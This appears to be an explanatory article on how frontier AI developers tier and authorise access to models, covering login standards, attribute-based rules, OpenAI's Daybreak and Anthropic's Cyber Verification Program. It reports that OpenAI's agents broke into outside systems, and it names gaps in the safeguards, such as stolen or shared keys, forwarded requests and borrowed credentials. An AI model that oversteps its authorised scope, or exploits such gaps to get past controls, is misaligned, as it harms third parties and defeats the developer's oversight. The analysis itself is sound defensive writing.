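# Who may use frontier AI models: access tiers and authorisation for APIs and weights

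## How a service decides who may use a model

Access control for AI models is how a developer decides which people, organisations and programs may use a model, and under which safeguards. Most people use the most capable models through a hosted endpoint, which means the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send it requests over the internet, either through a chat page or through software that connects to an application programming interface (API). Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

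Developers of hosted models sometimes give users different levels of access, called access tiers. A user's tier determines which models they can use and which safeguards apply to their requests. Some users get only the general release. Others get a more capable model, or the same model with reduced refusals, which means that the model or its filters block fewer of an approved user's requests in a sensitive field. OpenAI and Anthropic both run tiers for cybersecurity work.

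The developer uses claims to place a user in a tier. A claim is a single statement about a user or an organisation, such as an email address, an employer, a role or a nationality. The developer can seldom check a claim directly, so it relies on a source such as an employer, a company register, a firm that examines passports, or sometimes just the applicant. Much of an access control system exists to carry claims from these sources to the developer.

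### Proofing, authentication, authorisation and monitoring

An analyst who looks for flaws in a regional bank's software might want a model to help her reproduce a known attack, so that she can test whether the bank's fix works. Four separate steps govern her use of the model, though people often treat them as one.

Identity proofing establishes that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. It happens once or at long intervals, and it needs evidence from outside the system, such as a passport or an entry in a company register.

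Authentication happens at login and shows that the person logging in controls the account's credential. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), which specifies a common login standard, defines authentication as achieving "sufficient confidence in the binding between the Entity and the presented Identity".

Authorisation is the decision to permit or refuse a user's request. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) strictly separate it from authentication in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They note that a system can authorise a request without any information that identifies the user. It may be enough to know that the user holds a certain role.

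After granting access, the developer can monitor how an account uses the model. It can log when and how often the account sends requests, and it can also keep the prompts and answers. This content reveals the most about misuse, but a security team is least willing to share it because it may include customer data or describe weaknesses in the team's own defences. Competing developers have a commercial reason to ask for less of it, because some customers will choose the provider that keeps fewer records.

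One step can fail while the others still work. A thief who takes over the analyst's account defeats authentication, even though the proofing behind the account is sound. If the analyst herself starts attacking other companies, she will still pass proofing and authentication, and probably authorisation too, so only monitoring is likely to catch her.

### A federated login, step by step

The bank already runs a login service for its staff, and neither the bank nor the model provider gains much from a second set of passwords. They can instead use identity federation, in which a service accepts logins and claims from login systems it does not run. The bank's login service is the identity provider. It authenticates the analyst and issues an assertion, a signed message that passes claims about her to another system. The model provider is the relying party, the service that accepts the assertion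 and acts on it.

The two dominant standards are SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) and OpenID Connect. SAML is older and carries its assertions as XML documents, while OpenID Connect uses compact signed tokens. OpenID Connect adds a layer to OAuth 2.0, a framework through which one application obtains limited access to resources held by another. OAuth alone gives the application no standard information about who logged in or how, so OpenID Connect supplies this in an assertion called the ID token. The Janssen Project's *OpenID Connect ID Token*, part of the documentation for its open-source login software, likens this token to a SAML assertion, which must contain a statement about the authentication and may also contain a statement of the user's attributes. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published the OpenID text as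 its own standard, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

Before the first login, the bank and the model provider exchange settings. The model provider receives a client identifier from the bank's identity provider and learns that system's address and public keys. The most common form of OpenID Connect login then works as follows.

1. The analyst enters her work address on the model provider's login page. The provider recognises the bank's domain and redirects her browser to the bank's identity provider. The redirect carries the client identifier and, usually, a nonce, a random value for this login alone.
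2. The identity provider authenticates her by whatever method the bank has chosen. This may be a password and a code from her phone, or it may be phishing-resistant authentication, which uses a cryptographic credential bound to the genuine site, so that a fake site cannot capture and reuse it.
3. The identity provider sends her browser back to the model provider with a short code. The model provider exchanges the code for the ID token over a direct encrypted connection.
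4. The model provider checks the token, finds the matching account and opens a session.

The token includes an issuer, a subject (the identity provider's permanent identifier for the analyst), an audience and an expiry time. Sakimura and colleagues list the checks on the token, each of which blocks a particular attack.

The issuer named in the token must exactly match the identity provider's address that the model provider has on file. Otherwise the model provider could accept tokens for the bank's staff from anyone who set up an identity provider.

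The token's audience must include the model provider's own client identifier, and the provider must reject a token that also lists audiences it does not trust. Suppose the analyst logs in to a catering website with her work account. The website's operator now holds a genuine token about her, signed by the bank. The audience check stops the operator from using that token to log in to the model provider as her.

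The model provider checks the token's signature with the issuer's public keys to confirm that the issuer made the token and that nobody has altered it since. If the provider fetched the token directly from the issuer, as in step 3, the specification lets it rely on the encrypted connection instead of checking the signature.

The token's expiry time must be in the future, with a few minutes' allowance for differences between clocks. If the provider sent a nonce, the token must contain the same value, which makes it harder to replay an old token. A provider that skips one of these checks can let in the wrong person.

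After the checks, the provider still has to map the claims to an account. Only the issuer and subject together can serve as the unique identifier, because the issuer may never reassign a subject identifier. A person's email address can change, and an employer may give a former employee's address to a new one. Sakimura and colleagues therefore forbid relying parties to use an email address, phone number, username or name as the unique identifier. If the provider keyed its accounts to email, a new recruit who took over the analyst's old address would also take over her reduced refusals.

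A valid signature on "role: security analyst" proves that the bank's system issued the claim, but not that the claim is true. A manager or a personnel clerk typed it into that system. The standard also lets an identity provider pass on a claim that another body has signed, or a reference from which the relying party can fetch the claim. In one of the specification's examples, a credit agency supplies a person's credit score by reference, and a professional body could supply a certificate in the same way.

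Claims can also be absent, and by default the login succeeds without them. If the identity provider does not return a claim that the relying party requested, it must not raise an error for that reason alone, even if the request marked the claim as essential. However, the login must fail if the relying party makes a particular level of authentication essential and the identity provider cannot meet it. The model provider needs its own rule for interpreting a missing employer or role, and a careless rule would treat the missing value as harmless.

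Programs also need access, but they have no browser to redirect to a sign-in page. Many use an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who has it. With workload identity federation, a program instead uses a signed token from the platform it runs on to get short-lived access, so there is no stored key to steal.

### Roles, groups and the removal of accounts

Once the model provider knows who the analyst is, it must decide what the analyst may do. The simplest method is a list of approved users for each model. Hu and colleagues point out that such lists are weak because the owner of the resource decides on access in advance, when adding a name, and the decision stands until somebody thinks to review it. People change jobs and keep their old permissions, which pile up over the years.

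Administrators can save work by attaching permissions to a role such as "security analyst", or to a group, and then adding people to it. Adding people is part of group membership management, which the bank usually handles in a federated arrangement. If the model provider agrees to give everyone in the bank's "vulnerability research" group the cybersecurity tier, any administrator who can edit that group can then grant the tier, including administrators the provider has never heard of.

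Federated login passes information to the model provider only when somebody logs in. When the analyst leaves the bank, the bank closes her login and she cannot start a new session. But the provider is not notified, so a session that is still open, or an API key she created earlier, may keep working. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) closes much of this gap. It is a standard protocol that an employer's directory uses to create accounts at other services, update their details and group memberships, and deactivate them. When the analyst leaves, the bank's directory can send a deactivation message, and the provider can close her account and revoke the keys that depend on it. The message will be late if the bank is slow to update its records, and it does not affect keys that the provider has not tied to the account.

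Roles are also poorly suited to access that depends on conditions. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that staff may open only from certain places and only after recent training in data protection. An administrator using roles alone has to create a new role for each combination of conditions, and many of these roles have hardly any members. Practitioners call this "role explosion".

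### Rules over attributes

Attribute-based authorisation deals with this by deciding each request when it arrives, with a rule over attributes of the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Lists and roles are special cases of it, according to Hu and colleagues, since a list tests the single attribute of identity and a role-based system tests the single attribute of role. Their standard example comes from a hospital: nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A rule for the bank's analyst could read:

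> Allow a user to reproduce exploits with the cybersecurity model if the user is a security analyst, works for a verified defender, and logged in with a phishing-resistant method.

Two components apply the rule. The policy decision point gathers the attributes, evaluates the rule and returns a yes or a no. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and carries out that decision. For a hosted model, the enforcement point might be the gateway through which all API traffic passes, or a filter that can block the model's output before it reaches the user. The two components can come from different suppliers. In an example system that NIST built with several companies, the federation server, the decision point and the enforcement point were separate components.

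This arrangement is practical for a service with many thousands of customers because nobody has to name the analyst in advance. She gets access on her first day if she has the right attributes. If the provider withdraws the bank's status as a verified defender, the next request from anyone at the bank fails, with no change to the rule.

The drawback is that the service depends on whoever supplies each attribute. In this rule, the role comes from the bank's directory, the employer's status from the model provider's own review, and the login method from the identity provider. Hu and colleagues suggest that systems record how far to trust the authority behind each attribute, how fresh the attribute is, and how often someone validates it. A system can use this information in its decision, so that a two-year-old review of the bank would count for less than one from last month.

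A hospital folder is labelled when it is created, but a prompt to an AI model arrives as free text. A classifier, often itself a model, has to infer whether the prompt asks for exploit reproduction or for help with an attack on a live target. If it mislabels the request, the provider will make the wrong decision even if the rule is right and every claim about the user is true.

### Three scales of assurance

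There is an established vocabulary for how much confidence to place in a login. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the fourth revision of SP 800-63, give US federal agencies three scales, each running from 1 to 3. Earlier versions had a single scale from 1 to 4, as the identity strategist Eve Maler recounts.

| Scale | What it measures | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity assurance level (IAL) | Confidence that the account belongs to a particular real person | Whether that person is the one logging in today |
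| Authentication assurance level (AAL) | Strength of the login | Who the person is |
| Federation assurance level (FAL) | Security of the assertion as it passes from identity provider to relying party | Whether the claims inside it are true |

In its *Change Log*, NIST says it made the split so that the strength of a login and confidence in a claimed identity could be treated independently, and it gives strong pseudonymous authentication as an example. Such cases are common in security research. A researcher may have published under an invented name for ten years and log in with a hardware key that no fake site can exploit. Her login is as strong as logins get, but the model provider doesn't know who she is. Conversely, someone may show a passport to an official in person and then log in with a password he also uses on six other websites. A high federation score would help with neither problem,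 because it would show only that the assertion reached the model provider safely, whatever the assertion contained.

When a developer calls its users "verified", the word could refer to any of the three scales, none of which measures what the person intends to do.

In the latest revision, NIST added identity-proofing controls against forged media such as deepfakes, and expanded its federation model to include digital wallets that users hold themselves.

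### Why developers use tiers

The analyst's request shows why one policy for everybody works badly. A working reproduction of an attack lets her confirm that the bank has fixed the flaw, but it would also let a criminal break into a bank that hasn't. Both could send the same request, so a developer that judges only the text must either refuse both or help both. To treat them differently, it has to learn something about who is asking.

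*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and gave the first full account of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents the user from using the system harmfully or removing its restrictions. Shevlane distinguishes controls within the software from procedural controls on who may use it and for what. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Access tiers are procedural controls, and Shevlane mentions tiers for different types of user.

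His main example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that approved users could reach only through OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Access depended more on the intended use than on who the user was, while the newer tiers give much more weight to the user's identity.

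Shevlane considers the objection that this concentrates power in the developer, which may have a commercial interest in the outcome. He answers in part that free distribution doesn't spread that power, because a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. He would rather see governments or independent bodies set the standards for access, and he suggests a central repository whose expert staff would decide for many developers. This is a fair answer about who ought to hold the power, but it leaves the power with the developer until such a framework exists.

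In June 2025 a group of researchers proposed a more detailed scheme for cybersecurity, called differential access. It aims to help defenders gain more from a model's abilities than attackers do, by promoting use among defenders as well as restricting it for others. It has three main approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable.

- "Promote access" suits lower-risk abilities. The developer opens them widely, perhaps by releasing the weights, and may add discounts or early access for defenders who matter most.
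- "Manage access" suits abilities of medium and higher risk, and it is the approach that resembles the present tiers. In the illustrative version, large software makers and security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can have it write a proof-of-concept exploit but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards.
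- "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the reach of a state. A handful of defenders get access, or nobody outside does and the operator runs the tests for them as a service.

To choose between them, the developer first grades the model's skills on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall grade is its highest grade in any area. The developer then grades the defenders by their maturity (their ability to use the model securely) and by how much others depend on them.

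These two criteria can conflict. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets, but many lack the staff to pass a strict review, so tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. The proposed remedy is to favour suppliers whose products protect many weaker organisations, which seems sensible but leaves a small utility dependent on what its suppliers choose to build. Tiers also give defenders a head start only until attackers get a comparable model, either by stealing a restricted one or by using an open one slightly behind the best. Most defenders don't benefit from that head start if the tier keeps them out.

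### Endpoints and weights

All of these arrangements depend on the user having to keep using the developer's servers. Shevlane gives two reasons why shared files are different. A developer cannot take back information it has shared, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Recipients can also pass the information on, so the developer's judgement of the first recipient may not hold for later ones.

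Developers also cannot prevent misuse by withholding part of a model. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The model produced nothing without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot. Shevlane argues more generally that no level of disclosure limits people to beneficial uses of a model.

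Developers can use technical measures to protect the weights they share. They can encrypt the parameters so that the model performs well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can hold. They can also make retraining harder by building the model so that small changes to the weights ruin its performance, or issue licence keys that expire. Shevlane calls such protection an uphill struggle because the user controls the machine, and a determined attacker may still recover the model.

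A developer can at least choose who receives the file. Gated weights are parameters that a user can download only after applying or accepting terms, and the developer may ask for the same claims as for a hosted tier. But the developer makes that decision only once, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer later learns about the person who has it. The provider of an endpoint can decide again at each request, so it can refuse the analyst's next one if she leaves the bank or the logs show her attacking strangers.

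## OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. Its access scheme, Daybreak Trusted Access, gives approved defenders fewer refusals on some general models and access to a few specialised models that ordinary users cannot use. The scheme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's help pages described each tier's rules in detail.

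### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Blue and Red

OpenAI started the programme in early 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber, and soon added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with filters that blocked fewer of their requests. A smaller group got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing, which involves attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

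OpenAI published two example requests to show how the access levels differ. The first asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in a web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. With Trusted Access, the same model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked against it. The second asked the model to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered a plan for checking systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack workflow and tried it on a local test server.

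In June OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber as the governance model for Daybreak. On 10 August it replaced the levels with Blue and Red. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates at several AI companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the model beats its general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Defenders without Red access therefore now lack some capability as well as permission for some tasks.

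### What each tier changes

Filters around the model can block a request, or the model can refuse it because of its training. At launch, Blue removed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then the main general model, but did not change the model's trained refusals.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of how often a model carries out advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI chose these requests because they were advanced, so the figures are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with code review or malware analysis. But a defender who needs to develop exploits gains almost nothing from Blue. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers have complained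 that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

At the end of November, OpenAI listed the models as follows.

| Model | No Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
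| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A customer's tier affects the safeguards on both general and cyber models, but it determines access only to the cyber models. Reduced refusals on newer general models tend to require the higher tier, though this can change as the models age. For example, OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

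A test by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates what the safeguards on the newest models are meant to prevent. The institute switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber protections and told it to obtain an administrator's encrypted password from a simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The network was smaller than a real one and had no security staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the model could have avoided detection.

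### Approval, enablement and activation

The analyst gets fewer refusals only after OpenAI approves the bank, the bank's administrator enables Daybreak for her, and she turns it on for the request.

The bank first fills in an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the bank's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says the decision applies to specific users, models and products, and to a specific workspace or API organisation. Approval for Blue does not include Red, and OpenAI says no contract or purchase guarantees either.

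Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. They go through a check of their government ID and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Approval alone does not give the bank's staff access to Daybreak, because its controls are off by default. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex share one set of controls and the API has another, and enabling Daybreak in one does not enable it in the other. For ChatGPT and Codex, the owner of the bank's workspace enables Daybreak for a role and assigns people to that role, directly or through groups. For programs that use the API, an owner of the bank's API organisation enables it for a project, which is a part of the account with its own keys. The account's default project is not eligible, and someone who owns only the project cannot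 change the setting.

In June, OpenAI still told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. Project controls are much more convenient for a bank that also runs a customer chatbot on the API, but the chatbot and the security tools can now share an organisation. They stay separate only if the settings are correct and nobody uses the wrong project's key.

OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), which also covers enterprise workspaces, says that a user with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, and that a rule allowing something overrides a rule denying it. If Daybreak roles combine in the same way, an administrator who wants to block the analyst has to remove every role that grants access, because adding a role that denies it won't work. Groups can also synchronise with the bank's directory through SCIM, in which case whoever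 edits the directory controls who gets the tier.

The last step is activation. In the Codex app, the analyst turns on a switch that is off by default. A program using the API sets a field in its request to Blue, Red or standard. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits the field, the model uses standard safeguards, which is the safe default. Some older models keep their earlier behaviour in products that have no switch. Activation mainly keeps routine work under standard safeguards. It doesn't vet the user, since anyone whose administrator has enabled Daybreak can turn it on.

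A request may still fail after all this, because some filters and model refusals remain. This makes faults hard to trace, since the analyst may see the same refusal whether the bank lacks approval, her program has the wrong key, her switch is off or her request breaks a policy. OpenAI suggests testing a new setup with the exploit request from its May demonstration, but warns that a refusal does not prove that access is missing.

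### The rule for GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. For a request through the API, the help pages amount to this rule:

A request is allowed if it meets all of these conditions. OpenAI must have approved the organisation for Daybreak Red and, separately, for GPT-6 Cyber. The request must go through a non-default project in which an API organisation owner has enabled Red, carry a key that belongs to that project, and come from an IP address on the organisation's allowlist. It must also name GPT-6 Cyber as the model and set the Daybreak field to Red. The project must either let OpenAI retain data or have Private Safety Processing set up.

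OpenAI can vary some of this, since it calls the allowlist the default and says that projects without data retention "generally" need Private Safety Processing. It requires every Red customer to enforce single sign-on, which means staff log in through their employer's identity provider.

No single part of the rule is enough to grant access. Setting the field to Red does not give a customer access to a model that OpenAI has not approved for that customer. Someone who steals the project's key can't use it from an address outside the bank's allowlist.

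The condition about retained data addresses the conflict between privacy and monitoring. Some customers have a separate arrangement, Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers. Private Safety Processing presumably runs safety checks on this traffic without keeping it in the usual way.

None of the conditions identifies a person, because single sign-on applies only when someone logs in, and programs use a key instead. If a contractor on the bank's network copies the key from a colleague's script, every condition is still met. Only the bank can prevent this, by controlling who gets the key.

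### A Blue user in a Red-approved workspace

Suppose OpenAI approves the bank for Red because it has a red team, staff who attack the bank's systems as a criminal would. The administrator gives the red team access to Red and gives the analyst, who mostly reviews code, access to Blue. OpenAI describes a similar division at the web-hosting company GoDaddy, where developers use Blue for code review and security teams use Red.

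The exception in the table of models now applies to her. With Daybreak switched on for the request, the safeguards work out as follows.

| User | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue user, organisation approved only for Blue | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Blue user, organisation approved for Red | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards |
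| Red user, organisation approved for Red | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |

On GPT-6 Astra, the analyst inherits permission from her employer. OpenAI reviewed the bank, not her, and the bank requested Red for other people. She has the same tier as a Blue user at a company without Red, but she gets more help from the same model. If the bank lost its Red approval, she would lose some of her access to GPT-6 Astra. On GPT-6.2 Astra, she does not inherit permission, because someone has to enable Red itself.

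One argument for inheritance is that a Red-approved organisation has passed a separate review and must enforce single sign-on, so its staff probably work under better controls than most. But an administrator in a Red-approved workspace who picks Blue to keep developers on standard safeguards in Astra will not get that result unless a separate model setting blocks their access to Astra.

OpenAI's overview page describes the exception, but its onboarding and troubleshooting pages state that Astra keeps standard safeguards under Blue, without mentioning the exception. An administrator who set up the workspace from the onboarding page alone would misunderstand what the developers could do.

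### Login requirements

OpenAI tightened the login rules for individual members in stages. In May it announced that, from 1 June 2026, individuals using its most capable and permissive models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login rules. In July Biometric Update reported that individual members would also need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, and that anyone without one would return to standard access. A passkey is a cryptographic login credential that replaces a password, and a hardware-backed one stays on a physical device. OpenAI repeated the September date in August, but by late November it was giving 1 October as the deadline for existing users. The later date may have been a postponement or a grace period.

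When a user registers a security key, it sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. The key must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard, and its private key must be impossible to copy off the device. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not meet these requirements, though the user may keep one as a second way to log in.

An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off Advanced Account Security or by having no qualifying key left. Buying a new key is not enough to regain access. The user must also verify their identity again and reapply, which makes sense because somebody else may have controlled the account in the meantime. Recovering an account requires a saved recovery key and a 48-hour wait. Support staff cannot bypass this process, so an impostor cannot persuade them to reset an account.

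Employees whose companies manage their accounts cannot use Advanced Account Security, so in May OpenAI let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication. Oddly, a company could therefore get a more powerful AI model on its own word about how its staff log in, while a freelance researcher on Blue must prove with a signed message which model of key she owns.

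OpenAI could partly verify how bank staff log in. The bank's identity provider can include the login method in its assertions, and OpenAI could reject logins that lack the right one. This would catch misconfigured systems and accidental exceptions, but not a dishonest bank, because the bank's own system writes the assertion. The single sign-on requirement for Red sends staff through the bank's login service, but it also doesn't establish how strong that login is. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber came with further identity and account-security requirements, so the rules for that model may be stricter.

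### What OpenAI can check for itself

OpenAI can see each request's project, key, IP address and Daybreak setting, and usually the prompt and answer. It relies on Persona for evidence that a company or person is real, and on the customer for much of the other information, including whether the people in a group do security work and whether a project is internal.

Users can also lose access because of a fault at OpenAI, even if their hardware keys work properly. OpenAI has said that a technical issue affected its verification of individual Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologised and asked their owners to reapply.

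Customers may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they must accept a policy against cyber abuse. The biggest gap is that the published conditions for a request do not include proof of permission. In OpenAI's May example, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a workflow for attacking a live website even though the request included only a placeholder address and no evidence of who owned the site.

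OpenAI already recognises web domains that companies have verified as their own, and it could close part of this gap by asking for the same proof before a model attacks a domain. This would work for a bank testing its own website, but not for a penetration tester whose permission comes from a client's contract, or for a machine on a private network with no public name. In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would need more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

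OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑6 Cyber describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should stop an agent from leaving the approved network and entering someone else's, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during the summer. But the user sets the scope, so if a dishonest user lists a competitor's server, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will attack it. OpenAI's main defence against such users is monitoring, and for GPT‑6 Cyber it added more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

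OpenAI also bans customers from reselling Daybreak, passing other people's requests through it or building it into a product. Without this ban, one approved company could share its access with thousands of unvetted people. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the exception, a partner programme that lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build Daybreak's abilities into their own services.

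The rules are less clear for security consultancies. OpenAI permits tests on other people's systems with explicit authorisation, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. This could mean that a consultant may use Daybreak on a client's network but may not let the client use it. A consultancy would be wise to check with OpenAI before relying on that interpretation.

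The technical rule cannot enforce the ban by itself. If the bank forwards a stranger's request through its approved project, the request arrives with the same key, address and settings as the analyst's. OpenAI could detect it only from unusual content or traffic volume.

### Changes in December 2026

On 2 December OpenAI announced another model, GPT-6.2 Cyber. According to the company's post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026), eligible customers would get early access through the API, Codex and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Bedrock customers could already use GPT-6 Cyber through Red, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through Blue.

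Customers on Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval, but they connect through their Amazon accounts, so OpenAI's conditions about projects and keys can't apply in quite the same form. Who gets access also depends on how Amazon and the customer manage those accounts.

OpenAI also offered up to $25 million in Amazon credits to customers in essential services, at $50,000 each, enough for 500 customers. The credits could help a water utility that can't afford the models, but the utility would still have to pass the same review as JPMorgan Chase, which already uses the models on Bedrock.

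## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Daybreak, gives approved security workers fewer refusals on Claude models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, which include the same models and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its cyber models for Daybreak Red. Anthropic started in April 2026 with a much narrower scheme and chose nearly all the participants itself.

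### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided against a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead provided the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

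The choice of members fits the differential access proposal, which favours suppliers whose products protect many weaker organisations. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A fix from the maintainers protects everyone who installs the update.

Such a short list also needs little identity checking, since Anthropic already knew the identity of members such as Microsoft. But Anthropic relies on each member to control its own staff and contractors, and outsiders did reach Mythos Preview through someone else's credentials.

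The findings also needed protection, because attackers could use a list of unfixed flaws. Partners asked for assurances before they shared sensitive findings, so Anthropic put confidentiality terms in their agreements. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened these terms in May. Partners could then tell other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public about their findings, within the norms of responsible disclosure.

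In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). Many came from power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The project still had only roughly 200 members, so organisations that Anthropic had not picked, such as a regional bank, needed a way to request access.

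### From one tier to three

Anthropic had promised such a route in a footnote to its April announcement. The first version of the Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes how the program worked in July. The filters blocked "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which has almost no legitimate purpose, and "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability, which can also serve defenders. Approval lifted the block only on high-risk dual use.

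One recipient published an approval email from September. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, 2026) limits the approval to a single Anthropic organisation (one customer account with its own ID number) and to the uses the applicant described. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the approval if monitoring shows other activity.

This version gave a hospital's incident responders the same level of access as a firm that builds attack tools. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

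| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of known attackers, exploit and attack-tool development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
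| Plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Controls the organisation attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
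| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. The September email also ruled out command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. The new published list omits it, perhaps because red teams often need such infrastructure to imitate an attacker, but the list is not exhaustive. The tiers affect only the cyber safeguards. Biology has a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

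The bank's analyst probably belongs in Defense Access, because that tier covers validating vulnerabilities. Exploit development falls under Red Team Access. Prompts for the two can be nearly identical, so the outcome depends heavily on how the classifier labels hers.

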